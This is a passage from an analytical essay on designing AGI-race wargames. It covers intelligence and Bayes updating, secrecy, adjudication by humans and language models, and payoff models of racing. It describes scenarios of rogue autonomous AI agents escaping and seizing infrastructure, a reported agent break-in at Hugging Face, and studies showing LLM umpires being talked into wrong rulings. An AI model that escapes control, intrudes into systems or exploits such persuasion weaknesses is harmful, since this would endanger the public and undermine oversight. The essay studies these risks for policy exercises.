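A designer could use two rolls for each attempted theft, one to decide whether it succeeds and another to decide whether the victim notices. A victim that notices can improve its security or retaliate, while one that doesn't will make plans based on a lead it no longer has.

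Intelligence Rising has an optional rule for cheating on treaties. The facilitator asks each party in secret whether it will comply, and cheating is easier if the players put little work into verification. Because the facilitator asks everyone, having a private conversation doesn't reveal who is cheating. But the question also reminds honest players that they could cheat, which may be one reason at least one team usually cheats.

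### How an intelligence report can start a war

Suppose the American player thinks there is a 20% chance that China is one turn away from AGI. An intelligence report then describes China as "close". Such reports describe China this way 80% of the time when it really is close, and 30% of the time when it isn't.

Imagine 100 games that reach this point. China is close in 20 of them, and the report correctly warns the American player in 16. China is not close in the other 80, but the report gives a false alarm in 24. The player therefore sees 40 warnings, of which 16 are true:

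chance that China is close = 16/(16 + 24) = 40%.

This method of updating a belief is called Bayes' rule. If a second, independent report also describes China as close, the player applies the rule again, starting from 40%:

(0.4 × 0.8)/(0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3) = 64%.

Now suppose that an attack always works and costs the United States 50 points, while letting China win costs 100. If p is the chance that China is close, waiting has an expected cost of 100p, so the player should attack when p is above 50%. After one report, waiting costs 40 points on average and the player holds back. After two, waiting costs 64 and the player attacks, although there is still a 36% chance that China wasn't close. (An attack that can fail or start a wider war, like those in the previous section, would need a higher threshold.)

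The accuracy of spying can therefore decide whether war breaks out, though better spying doesn't always mean fewer wars. Suppose the player always waits for two reports before deciding:

| Correct warnings | False alarms | Belief after two warnings | Chance of war | Share of wars in which China wasn't close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 36% | 0% | None |
| 80% | 30% | 64% | 20% | 36% |
| 80% | 10% | 94% | 14% | 6% |
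| 100% | 0% | 100% | 20% | 0% |

With very poor intelligence, the player never attacks, because even two warnings aren't convincing. Moderately good intelligence is convincing enough to start a war but is often wrong. With perfect intelligence, wars are just as frequent, but the player attacks only when China really is close.

The two reports also have to be independent. If both come from the same informant, the second adds nothing and the player's belief should stay at 40%. A player who doesn't know that the reports share an informant will raise that belief to 64% and attack.

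China can try to prevent an attack by hiding its work. If this cuts the chance that spies correctly warn of the work from 80% to 50%, two warnings raise the American player's belief to only 41%, and there is no war. But secrecy can also make the American player more suspicious from the start. If the player's belief starts at 30% instead of 20%, a single warning from spies with the original 80% rate raises it to 53%, and the player attacks a turn earlier.

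The facilitator can apply these odds by rolling a ten-sided die for each intelligence report. The report contains a warning on a roll of one to eight if the rival is close, and on a roll of one to three if it is not. The facilitator should roll in both cases, since players will notice if rolls happen only when there is something to report.

In the collection from Perry World House and RAND, Karl Mueller points out that even if AGI could never make a disarming first strike possible, a government might attack because it feared a rival was about to gain that ability. Organisers should therefore record what players believe. Each turn, they could ask both players to write down how close they think the other is to AGI, then compare the answers with each side's actual progress in the debrief.

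Contributors to the same collection disagree about whether faster progress would help. Sarah Kreps thinks the main danger is a long period before AGI in which states can't judge each other's capabilities, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage replies that racing already leads companies to neglect safety and security, and that the consequences will get worse as AI improves. They are concerned with different dangers, so both could be right. An organiser could run fast and slow versions of a game, each with open and secret research, and count wars and accidents separately. The collection's editors add that competition may itself make openness less likely.

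### The Robot Insurgency scenario

Organisers can also release information in stages. Smith and colleagues did this in the Robot Insurgency scenario, which they ran four times over two months starting in spring 2025. In the first turn, players must respond to a cyberattack in Los Angeles without knowing who launched it. The attackers have targeted self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and the systems that control water and power. A fictional intelligence assessment describes similar attacks around the world.

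The players' advice depended heavily on whom they suspected. They wanted to confront China if it was responsible, but needed its help if the culprit was a rogue AI. If terrorists were responsible, the players thought they might need a broad international coalition, preferably including China.

They couldn't do all of this at once, so they looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested improving cyber defences for critical infrastructure and military command systems, isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots, drones and vehicles.

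Players in all four runs also worried about further attacks. They said uncertainty about these would push them towards more aggressive and preventive measures, even disruptive ones. They doubted the government could shut down vulnerable machines across the country, and wanted to know which ones were most dangerous. They didn't know which infrastructure to disconnect first, so they started with the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical sectors.

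In the second turn, set a week later, the players learn that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack, have spread through systems worldwide and are taking over factories. Nobody controls the agents or knows their goals, and the agents don't communicate.

All four groups now wanted to counterattack but weren't sure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which can disable electronics over a large area. They agreed that international cooperation, including with China, was vital, and wanted a back channel to Beijing for such an emergency. They also wanted backup systems for essential services such as finance, food and health care. One group pointed out that the AI had probably compromised the communications networks they would need to organise any of this. Two groups discussed what to tell the public, but players couldn't agree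 whether civilians should destroy machines that might be dangerous.

Learning who was responsible mostly affected players' advice about China, since they wanted to protect infrastructure and shut down dangerous machines regardless. They still wanted to know who had built or owned the agents and whether the attack was an accident. A rogue AI that escaped from a Chinese laboratory, for example, might call for both cooperation and blame.

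RAND's analysts based these findings on discussion notes rather than votes, so it is hard to say how strongly players felt about each option. Attribution was also likely to become a major concern because the organisers asked players to respond without telling them who the attacker was.

The players also knew they were in an exercise about advanced AI, so they probably suspected a rogue AI sooner than a real cabinet would. If the early evidence were four times as likely with a rogue AI responsible as with someone else responsible, a cabinet that started with a 2% suspicion would raise it to about 8%, while players who started at 40% would raise theirs to about 73%. They would suspect an AI even more if they knew the scenario was called "Robot Insurgency".

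Smith and colleagues suggest giving players in future runs a way to identify the attacker quickly. If these players gave much the same advice as earlier groups, faster attribution would matter less than the players thought.

IST's April 2025 exercise left more facts in doubt. Players began with ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a leading AI lab. They then saw signs of foreign interference and had to consider whether China had discovered AGI. Teams struggled with how to verify the intelligence and respond proportionately. This is probably closer to a real crisis, in which no one could quickly confirm who was responsible. But it makes the players' choices harder to interpret, because two groups that chose differently might disagree about what had happened, what to do about it, or both.

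### Keeping secrets during a game

Teams need somewhere to talk without their rivals hearing. Online games make this easy because each team can have its own video call, but the facilitators of Intelligence Rising found it harder to keep track of many calls and private messages than of a game where everyone met in person. But playing in person can make some secrets impossible to keep. A Chinese company team, for example, can hardly hide a project from the government team when the two plan their moves around one table.

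Written orders help keep actions secret and give the facilitator a record to use in the debrief. Every team should hand in the same number of slips each turn, even if some are blank, so that an extra slip doesn't reveal that a team is taking a secret action.

Some information will still get out. Players overhear each other or talk during breaks, and a facilitator may hesitate before answering a question that should have been easy. Real governments and companies have leaks too, so a designer could include them in the rules. For example, a secret project with a 10% chance of appearing in the press each turn has a 41% chance of appearing within five turns. The facilitator could then treat an accidental remark at the table as one of these leaks instead of asking everyone to forget it.

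The facilitator also has to remember what each team knows. With two players, this means tracking what each knows about the other. With four teams, each knows different things about the other three, so the facilitator has to track 12 sets of knowledge as well as the true state of the world. A facilitator who forgets that a theft went unnoticed may reveal it in the next world update.

Giving teams their results privately also takes time. If each of four teams has one secret action and one secret research project, and the facilitator spends two minutes on each, that takes 16 minutes a turn. A four-hour game with five to seven turns has 34 to 48 minutes per turn, so private results would use a third to almost half of the playing time.

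Fixed rules can reduce the facilitator's work. In the earliest version of Intelligence Rising, an expert facilitator had to make up a result for every public and secret action. According to CSER, later rules for resolving actions let facilitators run the game with less expertise. An assistant could also deliver the private results while the facilitator runs the negotiations, as long as both work from the same notes.

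## Deciding what happens: rules, dice, umpires and language models

Somebody has to decide whether an attempted theft worked before the facilitator can announce it or keep it secret. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) takes the main terms for this from a US Naval War College handbook. In rigid adjudication, fixed rules and data determine the result. In free adjudication, the umpire decides using professional judgement. In semi-rigid adjudication, the rules produce an initial result, which the lead umpire can change or overrule.

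Fixed rules treat every team alike, and anyone can check them. They work best for familiar events. Kriegsspiel's tables covered events that Prussian officers knew well, such as cannon fire on a line of infantry. Nobody has seen a government seize an AGI project, so a table for that would be little more than the designer's guess.

Matrix games, which are unrelated to the payoff matrices of game theory, lie between fixed rules and free judgement. A player argues that an action should work, opponents argue that it shouldn't, the referee sets a probability, and a dice roll decides whether it succeeds. CSIAC's *Adjudication in Wargaming for Discovery* credits the method to Chris Engle. According to the blog Wargaming Miscellany (2016), he first outlined it in a wargaming magazine in May 1988. To stop players from waffling, OpAnalytics suggests fixed formats for the argument, such as "pros and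 cons", in which one player gives the pros and the others the cons.

### One theft under three methods

Suppose the player representing the Chinese government wants to copy Alphabet's best model by bribing a contractor who services the company's data centres. China has five points of cyber power and Alphabet has three. Whenever the method calls for rolling a ten-sided die, the result is six.

**Fixed rules.** The rulebook gives any theft a 30% chance of success, plus ten percentage points for each point by which the attacker's cyber power exceeds the defender's. China therefore has a 50% chance and needs to roll a five or lower. It rolls higher, so the theft fails. The bribe makes no difference because the rule doesn't account for bribes.

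In **free judgement**, the facilitator decides what happens without rolling dice. For example, a facilitator who thinks a contractor could reach an engineer's laptop but not the trained model might rule that China gets some research code.

In a **matrix game**, China's player argues that the theft should work because the contractor already has a security pass and Alphabet has spent nothing on security for two turns. An objector replies that the model is such a large file that someone would notice the long transfer. The referee sets the chance of success at 60%, and the theft succeeds.

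| Method | Result | What the record contains |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Failure | Both cyber scores, the 50% chance and the roll |
| Free judgement | China gets research code but not the model | The result, and the reasons if the facilitator writes them down |
| Matrix game | Success | The arguments on both sides, the 60% chance and the roll |

An analyst can calculate from the fixed-rules record that two more points of cyber power would have cut China's chance to 30%. The record of the matrix game shows which arguments the referee heard. If the free umpire wrote down only the result, nobody can tell later whether Alphabet's security stopped China or the umpire doubted that bribes work.

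Secret actions are awkward in a matrix game because Alphabet's player can't object to a theft without learning about it. An assistant can argue Alphabet's side instead, though perhaps less forcefully than a player with a stake in the outcome.

### The facilitator's view of the world

In the early free-form games of Intelligence Rising, the results depended heavily on the facilitator's beliefs about how AI, companies and governments work, which Avin and colleagues call the facilitator's "world model". If the facilitator believed that export controls would cripple Chinese AI labs, export controls probably had that effect in the game, and players might have mistaken the facilitator's belief for evidence about export controls.

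The facilitators tried to keep their beliefs accurate by following AI research. They also asked players in the debrief to record any rulings they disagreed with. The debrief catches some mistakes, but players who share the facilitators' assumptions have no reason to object.

Free adjudication also made games harder to compare. If export controls worked in one session and failed in another, the players might have used them differently, or the facilitator might have judged them differently. The technology tree, the dice and the numerical scores for each team's powers therefore took some decisions away from the facilitator, while players' other actions remained open-ended.

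The facilitator's beliefs still matter a lot for some rulings. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that facilitators differed in how they ruled on the nationalisation of a company and on whether an advanced AI was safe. These rulings can determine who controls the most powerful AI and whether everyone loses. The facilitators shared lessons with one another, which probably made their rulings more alike, though not necessarily more accurate.

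Stephen Downes-Martin, a wargaming researcher whom Epstein cites, argues that umpires are the dominant players rather than impartial controllers, and recommends analysing their decisions in the same way as everyone else's.

If the designers had fixed the rules for every action, players couldn't have made moves that nobody expected. Even with rules for AI research, some players proposed products that weren't in the game or founded new organisations. The U.S. Army War College had mixed results with strict rules in earlier games, and its instructors warn that students can end up concentrating on the rules instead of the strategy.

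### One umpire and too many actions

If players can try anything, someone has to judge each action quickly. In Intelligence Rising, four teams take two actions each per turn, so the facilitator makes eight rulings a turn, or 40 to 56 in a game of five to seven turns. The actions may involve AI research, business strategy or relations between great powers, and few people are experts in all three.

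Umpires have even less time for each ruling in larger games. *Endgame* had about 40 players and lasted 90 minutes. If the players formed 13 teams, each team took one action in each of the three rounds, and the game master spent half the session on rulings, each ruling got about 70 seconds. This explains the complaint, mentioned earlier, that facilitators had too little time for creative strategies. A rushed umpire will probably favour plans that are familiar or easy to explain, which discourages the creativity that free adjudication should allow.

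Organisers can save time by preparing tables for common actions. For a theft with a 50% chance of success, one roll of a ten-sided die could settle both whether it works and whether the victim notices:

| Roll | Result |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | China copies the model and nobody notices |
| 3–5 | China copies the model, but Alphabet finds out |
| 6–8 | The theft fails and nobody notices |
| 9–10 | The theft fails and Alphabet learns who tried |

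Army War College instructors kept having to answer factual questions, such as how far an aircraft carrier can travel in 72 hours. They think a shared list of figures would speed up rulings and stop competitive students from calling them unfair.

For unusual actions, organisers can use a panel, which wargamers call a white cell when its members do nothing but adjudicate. Debating each of eight actions for five minutes would take 40 minutes a turn, so voting is more practical. The wargame designer Tom Mouat recommends that everyone estimate the odds independently and reveal their answers at the same time. The median is used as the action's chance of success. If five people say 20%, 30%, 60%, 60% and 90%, the action has a 60% chance, and the lowest voter can't change that by saying 10%. The spread of the estimates also shows how much the panel disagrees.

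A vote can't correct an assumption that everyone shares. *Beyond the Matrix* (2023), a set of UK government slides, warns that pooling people's estimates may reinforce group-think. If all five panellists believe that Beijing would never risk a war over AI, the median of their estimates will reflect that belief. Rotating umpires between sessions may help if they don't all come from the same circle.

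Organisers can also allow appeals, ideally before anyone rolls the die. If players can appeal afterwards, only those whose actions failed will do so, and any successful appeals will increase the share of actions that succeed.

Finally, umpires can write down their reasons. One sentence is often enough, such as "I assumed that contractors can't reach the trained model." A player who knows better can correct the assumption, and an analyst can later see which results depended on it. Facilitators of Intelligence Rising completed a report form for only 17 of their 43 games, so the others are less well documented. Giving reasons may also make a ruling easier to accept. Wargamers have a rule of thumb that players will accept a defeat if they understand why they lost.

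### Language models as umpires

A language model can read a long plan in seconds, so it is an obvious candidate for umpire. *Shall We Play a Game?* (Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 100 studies of AI in wargames and classified the games separately by how freely players can act and how freely the umpire can respond. In Free Kriegsspiel, players could only move army pieces, but the umpire could decide almost anything. In the board game Diplomacy, players can promise each other anything, but fixed rules settle the moves. Designers of AGI games can therefore let players invent actions without giving the umpire equal freedom.

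Matlin and colleagues think language models are particularly suited to games in which both players and umpires have a lot of freedom, such as matrix games. Few researchers had tried to automate these games before language models became capable enough. Matlin and colleagues also call for more research on safety and on explaining the models' output, because military organisations already use such games to think through real decisions.

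**Snow Globe** is a system for playing open-ended wargames with language models. People or language models can fill any role, including the umpire's. IQT Labs built it, and the lab's parent organisation, In-Q-Tel, has worked with the CIA on games that use it. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) describes the project in the CIA's journal.

In the system described in *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024), a moderator program called "control" begins each turn by sending every player a history of the game so far and asking for a response. Players can have different histories, which allows for secrets. Control then gives all the plans to a language model and asks it to combine them into a story of what happens over a period such as the next month. The prompt also tells the model to "include unexpected consequences,"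 which is enough to produce riots, accidents and other events that no player ordered.

Brennan and colleagues argue that language models' tendency to make things up, usually a fault, is useful here because an umpire has to invent plausible events. But Hogan and Brennen found that the model sometimes also invented plans for the players. It may be reasonable for the model to invent a riot in Taipei, but not an order from the American president. The model also often repeated itself from turn to turn.

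This is free adjudication with the model as umpire. The model describes what happened without first giving the odds, so a reader can't tell whether a failed theft was unlucky or hopeless. The designers could fix this by having the model state a probability and then rolling a die to decide the outcome.

**The Army War College** gives its model a smaller role. In the 2026 academic year, a few seminars used language models in the *Pacific Strategy* exercise about Taiwan. Instructors uploaded both teams' plans, the scenario book and each team's private instructions, and told the model to rely on these documents before anything on the internet. The model looked for where the plans clashed, recommended an outcome and drafted a timeline of events.

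The instructors decided the results of major battles themselves, and the model filled in the details. After one Chinese landing in southern Taiwan, the model estimated that two amphibious brigades had lost about 70% of their strength. An instructor briefed the students on the main results straight away, and a detailed report followed 30 to 60 minutes later. Instructors had to correct some facts the model had invented, but they found that the process became faster each turn.

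In this first trial, the model had no set criteria for judging the plans, so it generated its own, including how well each side balanced risk against decisiveness and worked with allies. These happened to match the course, but a model whose criteria favor alliances will tend to reward a team that makes them. Instructors could avoid this by setting the criteria beforehand.

The government's own AI tool kept freezing, so the instructors switched to commercial ones. They also worried that the scenarios, though fictional and unclassified, could still reveal how American officers think.

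### What automation saves

CSIS's *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI* estimates that a typical analytical wargame for the US government costs hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars. An AI umpire would save only part of this, since organisers also pay for players' time and travel. For a game like Intelligence Rising, the main benefit may be that the facilitator can listen to the players instead of working out results.

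Full automation also makes repetition faster. Snow Globe can play through an exercise about an AI accident in less than a minute, while a small group of people might take 20 minutes or more. Hogan and Brennen ran a crisis between two fictional countries 20 times for each of three pairs of leaders, with language models as the leaders and the umpire. War broke out once when both leaders wanted to avoid it at all costs, four times when only one did, and 14 times when both were willing to fight. Six of the 20 runs with two leaders willing to fight ended without a war, so a single run could easily have misled an observer. Hogan and Brennen caution against taking the exact frequencies too seriously, and the model's biases affect every run.

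### Inconsistent rulings and persuasive players

Language models can have different leanings. In Snow Globe tests, Mistral 7B, a small model, often favoured diplomacy even when it was playing a character who wouldn't. A larger model did this less. A model umpire with the same leaning might make treaties succeed too often, and players could mistake this for a lesson about diplomacy.

Epstein tested whether AI umpires are at least consistent. The test used 378 actions from nine games about a July 2026 incident in which AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. For each action, a player states the odds and lists pros and cons, the umpire sets a target number, and the roll of a 20-sided die determines the outcome. Epstein kept every roll the same and changed only the umpire.

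One player claimed that an action had a 60% chance of success, and the die showed ten. The game's rules set a target of nine and added two to the roll for the strength of the player's case, so the action succeeded. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which could choose its own numbers, set a target of 12 and added nothing, so the same action failed.

Epstein then had two models judge all the actions again. The table shows how many results changed between runs:

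| Model | When it could adjust the rules' numbers | When it chose its own numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 2.9% | 15.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 6.1% | 13.5% |

At these rates, an AI umpire judging freely would change about five to nine results if it rejudged the 40 to 56 open-ended actions in a game of Intelligence Rising, even with identical dice. An AI umpire that started from fixed rules would change one to three. The share of results that changed was only about three percentage points higher when switching between the two companies' models than when rerunning the same model, but nine games are too few to be sure of this difference.

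Human umpires may be no better. Epstein didn't test any, and a person who remembers a ruling can't really make it again from scratch. The test also measured consistency, not accuracy, so an umpire that made the same mistake every time would have scored perfectly.

Organisers can easily miss this inconsistency if they look only at how often actions succeed. A panel of four models turned 24 failures under the rules into successes and 16 successes into failures, but the total number of successes rose only from 271 to 279. The models could also report that they were unsure, but none did in 1,511 rulings. Wide disagreement within the panel did not identify the rulings most likely to differ from the rules.

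AI umpires can also be too easy to persuade. *Assessing Rule Adherence of LLM Adjudicators in Call of Cthulhu TRPG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on a horror role-playing game in which risky actions require a dice roll. When players described an action plainly, the models made the wrong call 3.6% of the time on average. The error rate rose to 9.6% when players claimed to be experts, and to 17% when they added plausible but irrelevant reasoning, such as that rough bricks make a wall easy to climb. Almost all the mistakes let players succeed without a roll.

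Newer models weren't always more accurate. GPT-5.4 made more mistakes than GPT-5, but GPT-5.5 made fewer than either. The most recent model tested, Claude Sonnet 5 from June 2026, was wrong 3.1% of the time overall, but 9.4% of the time when players used irrelevant reasoning.

This weakness matters most in matrix games, where players have to argue for their actions. China's player might plausibly argue that nobody will notice a theft from a modern data centre because it is highly automated, even though automated systems may be better than people at spotting unusual transfers. An opponent could point this out. The models tested by Chen and colleagues were given only one side's argument and had to decide only whether an action needed a roll, so the effect on a matrix game's odds could be smaller.

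Organisers could have one model restate each action in plain words before another sets the odds, but this might remove good arguments along with bad ones. *CriticaLLM* (2026) describes an automated game master that instead uses a separate model to check whether an action fits the rules and the story. The system also has to work around a limit on how much text a model can read at once. In a long AGI game, this limit could cause a model acting as umpire to overlook a treaty made in an early turn.

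Some rulings also matter much more than others. One conclusion from Epstein's nine games was about whether a new generation of AI agents resumed its predecessors' work, and it depended on 15 rulings. The number of games supporting that conclusion changed every time a model judged the actions again. Another conclusion depended on 190 rulings, and its count changed in only one of the repeat runs, by one game. Organisers could therefore identify the few rulings behind their main conclusions, give those to several human umpires, and let a model handle the rest.

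## How outcomes are scored and how the game ends

How the designer defines winning shapes the whole game, because players who know what counts as a win will work towards it from the first turn.

| Scoring rule | What it rewards | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| First to AGI wins | Speed, secrecy and attacks on the leader | AGI settles the rivalry |
| Points on several measures | Trading one goal off against another | The designer knows what each goal is worth |
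| Secret goals for each role | Bluffing, bargaining and guessing what others want | The goals resemble those of real governments |
| A loss shared by all if disaster strikes | Restraint, if the loss is bad enough | A disaster would spare nobody |
| No score, only a debrief | Acting as the character would | Players judge themselves honestly |

### What players do to win

If the rules award victory to the first team to build AGI, coming second is worth nothing, even if the race was close. A team that has fallen behind therefore has a strong reason to attack the leader or take a big gamble. This rule also tends to end the game when AGI arrives, so players don't find out what the winner does with it or whether the loser catches up.

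In the player briefing for Intelligence Rising, the second way to win is to hold a three-point lead over every other team in one power, such as cyber power, for a full turn. Only the gap counts, so a Chinese team with seven points of cyber power against an American five can reach the required lead by gaining one point or by reducing the American score by one. The full turn gives the other teams a last chance to narrow the gap, by breaking a treaty if necessary.

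This happened in the online session in which China attacked Alphabet. China was about to win through its lead in cyber power, so a US player agreed to ignore Alphabet's research into cyber weapons, in breach of a treaty the US had championed. Alphabet pursued AGI instead. The US player later decided that a Chinese victory would have been better than risking a loss for everyone, and wished for a version that all players could win together. A real American government might also break a treaty for fear of Chinese dominance, but in this session the three-point rule set the deadline for stopping China.

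In one game, China won by building safe transformative AI after the US had attacked it with nuclear weapons. In a record that lists only winners, this game would look the same as a peaceful Chinese victory.

Scoring several measures describes the outcome more fully, but the winner can depend on how the designer weights them. Suppose the United States finishes with eight points for AI and four for prosperity, and China finishes with five and eight. China wins by 13 to 12 if the measures count equally, but the United States wins by 20 to 18 if AI counts double.

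Secret goals allow more than one winner. In *AGI development role playing game*, the organisers can finish by declaring which groups met their goals, but this step is optional. If China wants to avoid American domination and the United States wants to keep its allies, both might succeed. Goals need careful wording, because a team told to "control the most compute" may keep buying chips long after a real government would have stopped.

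*Thoughts on AI safety megagame design* considers giving each faction specific public goals and having every other faction lose if the AI achieves its goals. Players would then have a reason to work together to keep the AI in check while still undermining each other. The essay also considers having no victory conditions, which its author finds more "scientific" but less satisfying to play.

In the debrief of the 2020 game, Avin and colleagues asked players to judge how well their role had met its goal. RAND's Day After AGI exercises also have no winner, since they end with advice to the President. Players in such games have little reason to exploit the rules. But they still have their own ideas of success, such as keeping pace with China or avoiding war. They can also revise these ideas afterwards. For example, someone who played a president and lost the race may remember peace as the original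 goal. Organisers can guard against this by asking players to rank a few possible endings before the first turn.

### World chaos as a shared cost

Gruetzemacher and colleagues call the competition in their game "implicitly zero sum", but the game also includes losses that all the teams share. These shared losses give the teams something to negotiate about, which they would not have if one side's gain were always the other's loss.

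In 2020, Avin and colleagues introduced "world chaos", a single measure of global instability. It represents many of AI's harmful side effects, including the possibility that excitement about AI distracts governments from problems such as inequality and climate change. Later versions track "global stability", which seems to be the same measure with the scale reversed, and everybody loses if it reaches zero. Gruetzemacher and colleagues formalized the conditions for victory and shared loss in the online version, and describe stability falling from 7 to 2 or 3 during play.

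An example shows why teams might let this happen. Suppose each new AI product earns its owner two points but adds one point of chaos, which takes one point from each of the four teams. A team that launches a product gains one point overall, whatever the others do, while the four teams together lose two. If all four launch one product, each gains two points and loses four, leaving it worse off than if nobody had launched.

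If players lose only when stability reaches zero, a game that starts with stability at 7 can lose six points without anyone losing, and players may not worry until it is nearly too late. At that stage, any team can threaten to push stability to zero unless it gets what it wants. Designers could avoid this by attaching a small penalty to each lost point, such as a cut to every team's budget.

The rules also have to score a shared loss lower than an ordinary defeat. Suppose a losing team can deploy an AGI that has only a 30% chance of being safe, and that winning is worth 10 points. If a disaster scores zero, the same as losing, the gamble is worth three points on average and the team should take it. The team should decline only if a disaster scores below about −4.3. If players are told only that "everyone loses", they have to decide for themselves whether losing together is any worse than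 losing alone.

### How bad does a disaster have to be?

The size of that penalty can determine whether players race. Suppose the United States and China each choose whether to race to AGI. Finishing first is worth 10 points and finishing second is worth nothing. If there is a disaster, neither side gets the prize and each loses K points. If both race, each finishes first half the time, but there is a 30% chance of disaster. If only one races, it finishes first and the chance of disaster is 15%. If neither races, there is no disaster and each gets 5 points.

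A country that races alone has an 85% chance of getting 10 points and a 15% chance of losing K, so it can expect 8.5 − 0.15K. If both race, each can expect half the prize 70% of the time, which gives 3.5 − 0.3K. The table shows one country's expected score:

| This country | Its rival | Formula | K = 20 | K = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Holds back | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Races | Holds back | 8.5 − 0.15K | 5.5 | 4 |
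| Holds back | Races | −0.15K | −3 | −4.5 |
| Races | Races | 3.5 − 0.3K | −2.5 | −5.5 |

When K is 20, racing is better whatever the rival does. A country that races scores 5.5 instead of 5 if the rival holds back, and −2.5 instead of −3 if the rival races. Both countries therefore race and score −2.5 each, though they would each score 5 if both held back, which is the prisoner's dilemma again. When K is 30, holding back is better whatever the rival does.

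The switch comes at the same point in both cases because racing always adds 3.5 points of expected prize and 15 percentage points of risk. The two cancel out when

0.15K = 3.5, or K ≈ 23.3.

An organiser's conclusions from this game would depend mainly on how it is scored. They could run it with K at 20 and report that great powers inevitably race, then run it with K at 30 and report that they cooperate.

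Leaving K out of the rules doesn't remove it, because players then supply their own. Organisers can estimate a player's K with one question before the game: what risk of disaster would you accept for an otherwise certain victory, rather than share the benefits and take no risk? Someone who would accept a risk r, and no more, values the gamble and the 5 shared points equally, so

r = 5/(10 + K).

A player who would accept a risk of up to 16.7% has a K of 20, and one who would accept up to 12.5% has a K of 30. Anyone who would refuse a 15% risk should hold back in this game.

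The example also assumes that both countries benefit equally from restraint, but a real agreement might freeze an American lead. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China won't accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. Suppose mutual restraint gives the United States 8 points and China 2, and K is 30. Racing alone is worth 4 points, so the United States would hold back but China would race. Salib wants Washington to threaten "throttling" to get a mutual deal. In this example, the threat would have to lower China's payoff from racing by more than two points.

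### RAND's model of the race

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, set out a similar game for RAND. Two countries each choose once, without knowing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risks. Exactly one of them will develop AGI. The model has four symbols:

- A is the payoff to the country that develops AGI first.
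- B is the payoff to the other country, which can still adopt the technology.
- x is the chance that a country at the baseline pace finishes first against one that accelerates. It lies between 0 and 0.5.
- c is the cost of the added danger, which both countries pay if either accelerates.

If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of finishing first. A country's expected payoffs are:

| This country | Rival at baseline | Rival accelerates |
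|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.5A + 0.5B | xA + (1 − x)B − c |
| Accelerates | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 0.5A + 0.5B − c |

Against a rival at the baseline pace, accelerating raises a country's chance of finishing first from 0.5 to 1 − x. That is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B), and it costs c. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

If c is larger, the two countries are in a coordination game with two stable outcomes, one where both keep to the baseline and one where both accelerate. Both countries prefer the first, but neither wants to keep to the baseline if the other accelerates.

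If A = 10, B = 0 and x = 0.1, the switch comes at c = 4. When c is 3, a country gets 5 points if both hold back and 6 if it accelerates alone, so it accelerates. When c is 5, accelerating alone brings only 4 points, so mutual restraint is stable. Making second place more valuable has the same effect as increasing the danger. Raising B to 6 lowers the switch to 1.6, so mutual restraint is stable even when c is 3.

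But no value of c makes restraint the better choice against a rival that accelerates, because in RAND's model one accelerating country causes the full danger and a second adds nothing to it. In the example with K, the second racer doubled the risk, so a large enough K made holding back better in every case. If the risk in that example were 15% whether one country raced or both did, a country facing a racing rival would do better to race, however large K became. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that their results could change if a second accelerating country added to the danger.

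When one racer causes all the danger, a country's choice depends on how much it trusts its rival to hold back. From RAND's payoffs, restraint is worthwhile if a country's confidence in its rival's restraint is above

(0.5 − x)(A − B)/c.

With the numbers above, a country needs to be 80% confident if c is 5, 50% if c is 8 and 20% if c is 20. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) similarly argues that restraint in real agreements is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained. Wagman thinks that shared warning signs and enforceable brakes could provide this confidence without trust. In a wargame, inspections could also provide it if players believe the inspectors.

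Game theorists often call this kind of coordination game a stag hunt, after two hunters who must work together to catch a stag but can each catch a rabbit alone. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* applies the idea to using nuclear weapons. If both countries could retaliate after any attack, neither could safely strike first, and peace would be stable as long as each can be assured that the other also wants it.

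Abraham and colleagues also analyse a version with many rounds. In each round, AGI fails to arrive with probability p, and the countries earn interim returns from ordinary progress in AI. Let C be a country's return when both keep to the baseline, and F its return when it accelerates alone. If each country sticks to one pace until AGI arrives, mutual restraint is stable when

((1 − p)/p) × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < C − F.

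With A = 10, B = 0, x = 0.1 and c = 3, the part in square brackets equals 1. If AGI has a 20% chance of arriving each round, restraint needs to earn only a quarter of a point more per round than accelerating alone; at 50%, it needs to earn one point more. A designer can therefore encourage restraint by awarding points every turn for safe, useful products, but those points matter less as AGI gets closer. Because AGI arrives at random, this version also avoids the problem of a known last turn.

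### Where other models differ

The countries in Root's models can sabotage each other, whereas those in Abraham and colleagues' model can only choose their own pace. Abraham and colleagues' model penalizes the countries for a disaster only when AGI arrives, but in Root's last model, risks build up before then, rather like world chaos, and can make cooperation worthwhile.

Martin and Kelly (2026) go further in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, arguing that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. If the rival's restraint is already assured, RAND's model leads to the same conclusion once c is large enough. For a state to hold back even when its rival races, an extra racer has to add substantially to the danger, as in the example with K, or second place has to be better than first. Second place could be better because a follower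 may be able to copy the leader's work at a fraction of the cost. If B is larger than A in RAND's model, holding back is the better choice whatever the rival does.

These disagreements therefore depend on how much danger a second racer adds, what second place is worth, and how fast risks accumulate. No game can establish these facts, but designers still have to put numbers on them or let the umpire do so.

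### Is there a race to win?

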